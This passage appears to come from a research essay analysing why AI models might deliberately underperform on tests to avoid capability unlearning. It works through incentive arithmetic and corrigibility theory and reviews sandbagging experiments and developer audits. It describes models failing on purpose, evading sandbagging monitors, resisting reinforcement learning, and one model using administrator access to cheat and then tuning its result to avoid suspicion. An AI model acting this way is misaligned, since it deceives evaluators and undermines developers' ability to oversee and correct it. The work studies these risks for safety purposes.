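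As an illustration, suppose that, by the model's own standards, release with the capability is worth 10 and release without it is worth 4. If the developer catches the model underperforming, the outcome is worth −5, perhaps because the developer cancels the release.

If the model answers honestly, it scores above the threshold, loses the capability and gets 4. If it underperforms and the developer has a probability *p* of catching it, the expected value is

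(1 − *p*) × 10 + *p* × (−5) = 10 − 15*p*

This is more than 4 when *p* is below 0.4, so the model does better by underperforming if the developer has less than a 40% chance of catching it. At a 10% chance, underperforming is worth 8.5, more than twice as much as honesty, and at 60% it is worth only 1.

In general, underperforming pays when

*p* < (value with the capability − value without it) / (value with the capability − value if caught)

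The result depends heavily on the value if caught. If the developer went ahead with the unlearning and released the model anyway, that outcome would be worth 4 and the model would lose nothing by trying, so the formula would give 100%.

Now suppose that the developer removes the capability whatever the score. Honesty is still worth 4, but underperforming is worth

(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p* × (−5) = 4 − 9*p*

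This is less than 4 whenever the developer has any chance of catching the model. The model no longer has anything to gain by underperforming, even if it values the capability as much as before.

### Rules that weaken the incentive

Less drastic changes help too. Each row of this table changes one thing in the example and shows how low the chance of detection has to be for underperforming to be the model's better option.

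| Change to the example | Underperforming pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Unlearning badly damages other skills, so release without the capability is worth 1 | 60% |
| The developer keeps the original model for approved users, so release without the capability is worth 8 | 13% |
| The model thinks a high score has only an even chance of leading to unlearning | 20% |
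| The developer also removes the capability from half of the models that score low | 25% |
| Being caught is worth −50 | 10% |
| The developer removes the capability whatever the score | Never |

Changing the invented values would change the percentages but not the direction of each effect. Unlearning methods that do less damage to general ability would also weaken the model's incentive to resist. Keeping the original model available to approved users, as Li and colleagues suggest for cybersecurity, would help too if the model cares about what gets done rather than about doing it itself.

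Heavier penalties are less reliable than they look in the table. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with a reason to deceive will respond to a penalty by searching for forms of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They think a developer shouldn't build a system that runs this search, even if the developer expects the search to fail. They compare using penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread, so that the element competes with the heater.

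Removing the capability from every model has drawbacks. The developer has to choose the subjects in advance and accept some damage to related knowledge, even in models that were never dangerous. The rule may also shift the incentive to underperform to the retest. If the retest decides whether the developer repeats the unlearning, a model that kept the capability after the first attempt gains by doing badly. Data filtering avoids this problem as long as it works, because a model that never learned the subject has no capability to conceal.

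Safeguards that apply whatever the score, such as Anthropic's protections against using Opus 5 for known chemical and biological weapons, have a similar effect.

### The same incentive in a helpful model

The example doesn't require the model to be hostile. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about rogue AI in general. Its scenarios arise from systems trying to achieve their goals, without any malice towards people.

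Suppose a model's only aim is to be as useful as possible to its users. Some of them protect hospital computers and need a model that can find flaws before criminals do. The model could help them much less without its hacking skills, so it might value release with the skills at 10 and release without them at 4. It would then face the same choice as a model that wanted the skills for an attack.

Training a model to be more helpful could even strengthen its incentive to resist unlearning, by giving it more reason to value its skills. Preventing sandbagging also requires the model to care about being honest with its developer, or to give weight to the developer's judgement about which skills are too dangerous. A developer who checks only whether a model means well could miss this risk.

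### Before unlearning rather than during it

A model's behavior could affect unlearning mainly through its score on the earlier test. Once unlearning starts, the model has little influence, because in most methods the developer has already fixed the forget and retain sets, and the model can't block an update.

*Gradient hacking* is the hypothesis that a model could influence how training changes it by arranging its internal processing to keep the updates from changing certain traits.

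The distinction is less clear for methods that use the model's own output. To unlearn deception with PACT, for example, the developer must first collect cases in which the model deceives. A model that hid its deception would leave fewer examples to train on. A model that imitated a novice badly could also spoil the training target for ELM. Both possibilities are speculative, but a developer could reduce the risk by taking the examples or the target from a different model.

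### Whether models have stable preferences

The argument assumes that a model has goals to protect. The blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a program's goals have meaning only within the options its designers gave it. An ordinary chess program chooses among chess moves, and stopping someone from unplugging the computer isn't one of them. This is a good reply to the claim that any chess program is dangerous, but it is weaker for language models, which can write about almost anything, including their own training, and whose options include giving wrong answers on a test.

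A language model may still have no stable preferences about its future. Omohundro expected advanced systems to become consistent, because inconsistency wastes resources. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could keep travelling in circles without becoming any better off. Bostrom is more doubtful of a general pressure towards consistency, since an agent may lose little from inconsistencies that nobody exploits. A language model seems closer to Bostrom's case, because its training rewards good answers, and contradictory preferences about its own future would rarely make its answers worse.

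However, the argument only requires a preference that affects the model's answers during the test, not one that lasts for years, and instructions in the prompt could supply it. The preference's instability would still help the developer, who could repeat the test and go by the best score. If a model underperformed in 70% of separate runs, it would underperform in all five of five runs only about 17% of the time.

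### A model that would accept removal

Another objection is that a model can have preferences and still not want to keep the capability. Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that whether an agent would resist shutdown depends on all of its goals and how it weighs them. Survival may serve one goal, but the agent may have others, such as respect for what people want. A model facing unlearning could likewise value its hacking skills but care more about not being dangerous.

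Thorstad also argues that a request changes what an agent should believe. If people urgently ask it to stop, that is evidence that continuing would be harmful. A developer's wish to remove a capability is similar evidence. Suppose it convinces the model that keeping the capability has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster worth −40, and otherwise brings the usual 10. Release with the capability is then worth

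0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0

Release without it is still worth 4, so the model would want the capability removed and would have no reason to underperform.

The model might also dislike deceiving people. Thorstad discusses Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent reliably prevents its own shutdown if it prefers the expected results of staying on. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad thinks an agent with any respect for human preferences would also care about interfering. In our example, suppose the model counts deliberate underperformance as a loss of 3, whether or not it is detected. Underperforming is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 20%, and it is never worthwhile if the loss is 6 or more.

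Thorstad is fairly optimistic about how training carries over to new situations. He rejects a formal argument that treats behaviour outside the training data as unconstrained, since a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. By the same reasoning, a model that is honest on ordinary tests should usually be honest on a test where it could gain by answering badly. But most ordinary tests offer no such gain, so the model's good record on them is only partial evidence.

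Thorstad's objections seem stronger against the claim he is attacking than against the argument about unlearning. He doubts that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. A model doesn't have to be that reckless to sandbag. It could believe that its skills do more good than harm and that the developer is too cautious. His point about requests also applies less directly, because during the test the developer is asking the model to answer questions and may not have told it why the capability is a problem. Explaining the reasons before the test might help, although it would also tell the model about the rule.

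### Making a model indifferent

If a model minds losing a capability, the developer could try to compensate it. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a version of this for an AI that people can destroy with explosives. An AI that wants to survive will try to disable the explosives or control whoever holds the detonator. If it values being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it has no reason to bother. *Utility indifference* changes the agent's values to produce this balance. For outcomes in which a chosen event happens, the new value is

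new value = old value − expected value if the event happens + expected value if it doesn't

In the unlearning example, this would add 6 to the value of honest release without the capability, raising it from 4 to 10. Underperforming would still be worth 10 − 15*p*, which is lower if there is any chance of detection.

The compensation has to be almost exact, as Soares and colleagues show in a model of an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose carrying on is worth 10, shutdown is worth *s*, and the programmers have an even chance of pressing the button. The agent knows a trick that lowers this chance to 20%, but using it reduces the value of carrying on to 9. The trick pays if

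0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × *s* > 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *s*

which is true when *s* is below about 7.3. With a similar trick that raises the chance to 80%, the agent gains by causing its own shutdown when *s* is above about 10.7. Only between those values does it leave the button alone, and if the tricks cost 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to about 9.7 to 10.1. A model overcompensated for unlearning might similarly try to look more dangerous than it is. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes giving AI systems the goal of being shut down, has to answer much the same objection, that they would manipulate people into doing it.

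Even exact compensation has flaws. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent won't give up even a little utility to ensure that the systems it builds also obey the shutdown button. It may also try to "manage the news". Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of not being shut down rises to 10, and the agent receives 10 in compensation if the arm presses the button. It therefore expects 10 either way, although the coin's odds haven't changed. A model compensated for unlearning could similarly gain by arranging a high score whenever it expected release to go badly.

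Armstrong's method is also harder to apply to language models in practice. It requires access to the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and no one can find such a rule in a language model to edit. He also recommends tying the adjustment to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. A test score is different because the model's own answers determine it.

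*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a newer approach, in which the agent can refuse any update without losing reward. It therefore has no reason to avoid updates through tricks that would lower its reward. If it accepts an update, it receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus. In our example, with a 10% chance of detection, underperforming would be worth 8.5, while answering honestly and refusing unlearning would be worth 10. Under Hudson's scheme, answering honestly and accepting unlearning is worth 10 plus the bonus, so it is the best choice.

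Hudson proves that the resulting goals are corrigible under certain assumptions, including that the original goal places no value on its own preservation and that the agent cares only about the reward for its current action. The second assumption may be how the scheme avoids a negative result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which finds that no single reward summed over time can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements for a shutdown button in every situation. Hudson tested the scheme in simple grid worlds and by giving language models instructions in the prompt. Using it to prevent sandbagging would require training a language model to adopt the new goal, and a model could behave well in that training without adopting it.

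## Tests of whether models underperform to avoid unlearning

Researchers can test this argument by telling a model that a high score will lead to unlearning and seeing whether its score falls. Chaudhary ran such a test in March 2026 (*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*). Scores fell a long way, but only when another model had optimised the warning to lower them. AI companies also search the records of their own tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), and in 2026 they reported very few. Other groups have also published experiments on sandbagging.

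### Three versions of the warning

Chaudhary, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, gave each model a simulated folder with two files, one containing the test questions and the other explaining what would happen after the test. The model used a command-line tool to read the files and submit its answers. Chaudhary chose this set-up because a model in real use might come across such information in a file rather than in its prompt.

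The explanation came in three versions:

- The **control** said that low scores would trigger unlearning, which gave the model a reason to do well.
- The **plain warning** said that high scores would trigger unlearning.
- The **optimised text** gave the same warning in words that an attacker model had chosen to lower the score.

The attacker model wrote a version, saw how accurately the target model answered 20 questions, and tried again, for up to ten rounds. It stopped early if accuracy fell below 50%, and Chaudhary kept the version that lowered accuracy the most. (The paper calls the attacker GPT-4o in one place and Claude Opus 4 in another.) The models opened the explanation in every trial, so the differences in score come from its contents, not from whether they read it.

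Chaudhary used four tests: simple sums, school maths problems from GSM8K, the science and maths questions in MMLU, and all 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. The first three were multiple-choice, with 600 questions per condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | Control | Plain warning | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums | 99.8 | 99.7 | 26.5 |
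| | GSM8K | 94.7 | 94.5 | 17.5 |
| | MMLU | 80.3 | 80.8 | 57.3 |
| | HumanEval | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sums | 97.8 | 97.8 | 4.0 |
| | GSM8K | 93.2 | 93.8 | 39.8 |
| | MMLU | 81.8 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| | HumanEval | 82.9 | 87.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Sums | 98.2 | 93.8 | 8.3 |
| | GSM8K | 96.0 | 93.7 | 23.2 |
| | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.2 | 33.3 |
| | HumanEval | 86.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 |

### How far the scores fell

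The plain warning lowered accuracy very little. The largest drop was 4.4 points, for Llama on sums, or about 26 more wrong answers out of 600. This drop is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real.

With the optimised text, GPT-4o-mini got only 24 of the 600 sums right. Each sum had four options, so random guessing would have got about 150 right. GPT-4o-mini must have worked out most of the right answers in order to avoid them.

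A score that far below chance would also reveal that the model was sandbagging. It would do better to score just under the threshold, where it would look like a slightly weaker model. Chaudhary's results show that these models can fail on purpose, but not that they can aim for a particular score.

The models lost less on MMLU, where the drops ranged from 14 to 40 points. The code results varied most. Claude's score hardly moved, GPT-4o-mini's fell by 28 points, and Llama solved no tasks. Chaudhary suggests that tests requiring working code may be harder to sandbag on, but Llama's result is a strong counterexample.

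Chaudhary tried a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but left it out of the full run after it scored zero on code and MMLU during the optimisation rounds, apparently because it failed to produce valid answers. That is a good reason to distrust those two scores, but Gemini also got only 4 of 20 GSM8K questions right when given only a plain warning. Twenty questions is a small sample, and invalid answers might explain this result too, but the plain warning may have had a large effect on the one model missing from the table.

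### Planning to fail and then answering correctly

Chaudhary also searched the chains of thought of GPT-4o-mini and Llama for signs of sandbagging, using a list of 22 keywords and a classifier based on GPT-4o. The search covered only questions answered correctly in the control condition, so the model clearly could answer them. The table shows how often those signs appeared but the model still gave the right answer.

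| Test | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | 4% | 8% |
| GSM8K | 42% | 24% |
| MMLU | 78% | 42% |
| HumanEval | 63% | 0% |

On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini showed signs of sandbagging on 489 of 491 questions but got only 107 of them wrong. In one programming task, it wrote that it would cut off the last character of the output to keep its score down, but then submitted correct code.

Chaudhary calls this the intent–execution gap and thinks it depends on the task. Once a model has worked out a sum, choosing a different letter is easy. Chaudhary suggests that on harder questions, the model's knowledge of the subject overrides its plan.

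Part of the gap may come from how the experiment was done. The classifier flagged models for noticing that they were being tested as well as for planning to do badly, and its keywords included "being evaluated" and "threshold". A model that mentioned the warning and then decided to answer properly would therefore count as intending to sandbag. The attacker model also wrote separate texts for different tests, so some of the differences between tests may come from the texts. To support Chaudhary's claim that the task matters and the strength of the prompt doesn't, an experiment would need to use the same text on every test.

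### Replacing the chain of thought

Chaudhary then tested whether the models' written reasoning caused the wrong answers. In 2,419 cases, GPT-4o-mini or Llama had answered correctly in the control condition but wrongly after the optimised text. In each case, Chaudhary replaced the reasoning that preceded the wrong answer with the model's own reasoning from the control condition.

In 2,402 cases (99.3%), the original reasoning had shown signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the right answer. Chaudhary concludes that the models chose to fail and that their reasoning faithfully described that choice.

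This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because the replacement reasoning already contains the answer. In the paper's example, the question is 385 + 898, and the reasoning from the control condition works out 1,283 and names option D as correct, so the model only has to copy the letter. The test suggests that the models' answers follow from what they write, but it doesn't show why they wrote it. A more informative test would delete only the remarks about unlearning, cut the reasoning off before the answer, and let the model finish.

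According to the paper's abstract, sandbagging also occurred when the chain of thought showed no awareness of the test, but the body gives little support for this. Its percentages imply only three such cases out of 2,419, all from GPT-4o-mini. Those could easily be ordinary mistakes, since the same model got 13 sums wrong in the control condition. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal activations that doesn't appear in the body.

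Developers can't rely on keyword searches alone to detect sandbagging. On GSM8K, the keyword list missed 69 of GPT-4o-mini's 324 cases of sandbagging, and on MMLU it missed 46 of Llama's 255. GPT-4o caught these because it could recognise indirect phrasing.

### Self-preservation or following instructions

Chaudhary argues that the models underperformed to protect their own capabilities. They may instead have been following instructions. At least some of the optimised texts both warned the model about unlearning and told it to keep its score below a certain level. A model that follows instructions it finds in a file would score low whether or not it was trying to protect its capabilities.

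Chaudhary gives three reasons for rejecting this explanation. One is that the plain warning, which Chaudhary counts as an instruction to underperform, had almost no effect. But the plain warning contains no order. It only describes what will happen after a high score, which is all a model trying to protect its capabilities would need to know. Chaudhary reports that the models recognised the threat but still answered nearly as well as before. This result fits obedience better than self-preservation. It doesn't rule out self-preservation, since the models may have found the plain warning less believable or less serious.

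Chaudhary also points out that the models reasoned about protecting their capabilities, not about following instructions. But language models often repeat the wording of their prompts, and these prompts were about losing capabilities, so a model's statement that it must protect its skills could echo the prompt. The classifier can't show which explanation is right, because it checked for awareness of the test and strategic behaviour but didn't distinguish between motives.

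The third reason is that a model may try to underperform and fail. According to Chaudhary, a model that was just following instructions would follow them equally well on easy and hard tasks. But writing a program with a deliberate bug takes more skill than choosing the wrong letter, whatever the model's reason for doing it, so both explanations predict that models will fail to carry out the plan more often on some tasks than on others.

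The study lacks the comparisons that would separate the two explanations. Researchers could order the model to score low without mentioning unlearning. If scores fell just as far, the threat of unlearning would not be needed to explain the drop. They could also keep the persuasive warning but remove the order. Or they could tell the model that a high score would lead to unlearning in some other model, in which case a model protecting its own capabilities should have no reason to score low.

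If the models underperformed because they were obeying a text, the developer can keep such texts out of the test environment. If they did so to keep their capabilities, checking the files wouldn't help, because they might act on anything they had learned in training about unlearning.

The study shows that a well-chosen text can make these models fail on purpose. It is much weaker evidence that the models had goals of their own to protect, which is one of the conditions for having a reason to sandbag. The texts described the rule and encouraged the models to care about it, whereas a model that sandbagged on its own initiative would have to know about the rule and care about it without such prompting.

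All three models in the full run date from 2024, and much more capable models had replaced them by the time the paper appeared. The tests covered ordinary skills such as arithmetic, which nobody was going to remove from a model. A newer model might be better at controlling its score, but it might also be more likely to recognise that a threat to remove its arithmetic is implausible.

### Anthropic's checks of its own tests

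Companies have looked for sandbagging in tests of dangerous capabilities, without telling the model that a high score leads to unlearning. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes checking 1,000 test transcripts from April 2026 or earlier. These were all 403 transcripts from tests of the final model on subjects other than biology, and a random sample of 597 from biology tests of a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had trained not to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used this version for biology because ordinary refusals could have lowered the scores.

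Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of sandbagging, such as refusal or deliberate inaccuracy, and separately for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher then read every transcript that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for unusual or concerning behavior. These twenty transcripts all came from tests of the final model on AI research tasks.

Most cases had an innocent explanation. In some, the model had found a way to cheat but decided not to use it, which lowered its score. In five, it refused on ethical grounds only after submitting a good answer.

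Anthropic classified one case as possible sandbagging. Mythos Preview had to train a small model to make predictions. It used administrator access to find the correct answers and built several solutions that exploited them. The best had almost no error, but Mythos Preview reasoned that this would look suspicious and submitted one with an error of 0.89, which it expected to pass easily.

The model made its result worse because of how a person might interpret it. Anthropic doesn't regard this as typical sandbagging, because the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to seem less capable, but it found the behaviour concerning and hadn't seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models. A model that sandbagged to avoid unlearning would need a similar ability to predict what evaluators would think of its score.

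In June 2026, Anthropic reported a larger check on Claude Mythos 5, covering 240 transcripts on AI research, 500 on cybersecurity and 1,700 on biology. The biology tests again used a helpful-only version. Mythos Preview rated the transcripts, and the same cut-offs left nine for a researcher to read. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final model.

In six transcripts, the helpful-only version considered refusing a harmful or potentially harmful task but decided to make a proper effort. In two others, it wrote that it would not try its hardest on the most dangerous part of a biology task. Anthropic thinks this probably had little effect on its conclusions, since the work didn't seem noticeably worse and the model was open about its weaknesses.

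The model's stated motive in those two cases was to avoid causing harm, not to preserve its capabilities. But a model that holds back for ethical reasons could also look less dangerous on a test than it is. Training that removes refusals may not remove this reluctance.

### How much a clean check shows

Anthropic's method depends on the model revealing in writing that it is sandbagging. Mowshowitz objected to this when Anthropic described a similar check of 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he summarises Anthropic as saying that a model might not always write down its plan to sandbag, but would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it. He doubts that this will remain true, and expects it to stop being true just when sandbagging becomes dangerous.

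Anthropic's view has some force because a model has to sandbag often to make much difference. In the running example, it has to spoil more than a fifth of the questions, which would be at least 340 of the 1,700 biology transcripts if each covers one question. Suppose the model mentions its plan in only 1% of those. The chance that it never does so is

0.99³⁴⁰ ≈ 3%

If the model mentions the plan only once in a thousand times, the chance rises to about 71%. So a large check is good at finding a model that sometimes mentions its plan, but poor at finding one that almost never does. The rater must also notice the remark. In a separate experiment in the Mythos Preview system card, Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured transcripts it believed a Claude model had written, though the low cut-off for human review should reduce the effect of this bias.

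A model also has less reason to sandbag on these tests. Anthropic says none of the tests it checked for Mythos 5 was critical to its decisions about capability thresholds. The biology tests concerned the CB-1 threshold, which Anthropic already treats the model as having reached, so a low score would have gained the model little. Good behaviour on these tests is therefore only weak evidence of how the model would behave on tests whose scores decide what happens to it.

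A model also has to recognise a test before it can sandbag on it, and current models often recognise tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, the figure was 50.6%. Given these rates and its three days of testing, Apollo doesn't think the low rates of misbehaviour it found are much evidence of whether the model has the intended goals.

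A model that recognises a test won't necessarily score lower on it. In one of Anthropic's biology transcripts, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 worked out that it was probably in a safety evaluation and treated this as a reason to help. It might have been less willing if it had thought the request was real.

### Sandbagging that a monitor can't see

The models in Chaudhary's study nearly always wrote about the warning before they failed. Newer models can reveal less. When OpenAI prompted Astra to sandbag, the model seemed able to do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could also make it write less, which occasionally let it evade a monitor that saw only the reasoning.

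OpenAI was testing what Astra could do when told to, so these results don't show that it sandbags on its own. But they do weaken the argument that a model probably isn't sandbagging if its transcripts show no sign of it. OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When it writes none, a monitor can only check its actions, and OpenAI acknowledges that a deliberate failure can look just like a lack of ability.

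Mythos Preview showed a similar change. Anthropic told models to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. With more time to think, Opus 4.6 tended to mention the side task in its reasoning, where the monitor could see it, while Mythos Preview kept its reasoning on the main task. Anthropic took the low success rate as moderately strong evidence that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably carry out complex secret tasks. But giving wrong answers in a quiz is much simpler than these side tasks.

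Developers can also train a model to bring out an ability it is hiding. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk of sandbagging remains in its tests of how well models evade monitoring, because it didn't fine-tune the model for those tasks. Relearning tests train the model on correct answers supplied by the developer, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models they had deliberately trained to underperform could resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the attempts that would earn rewards.
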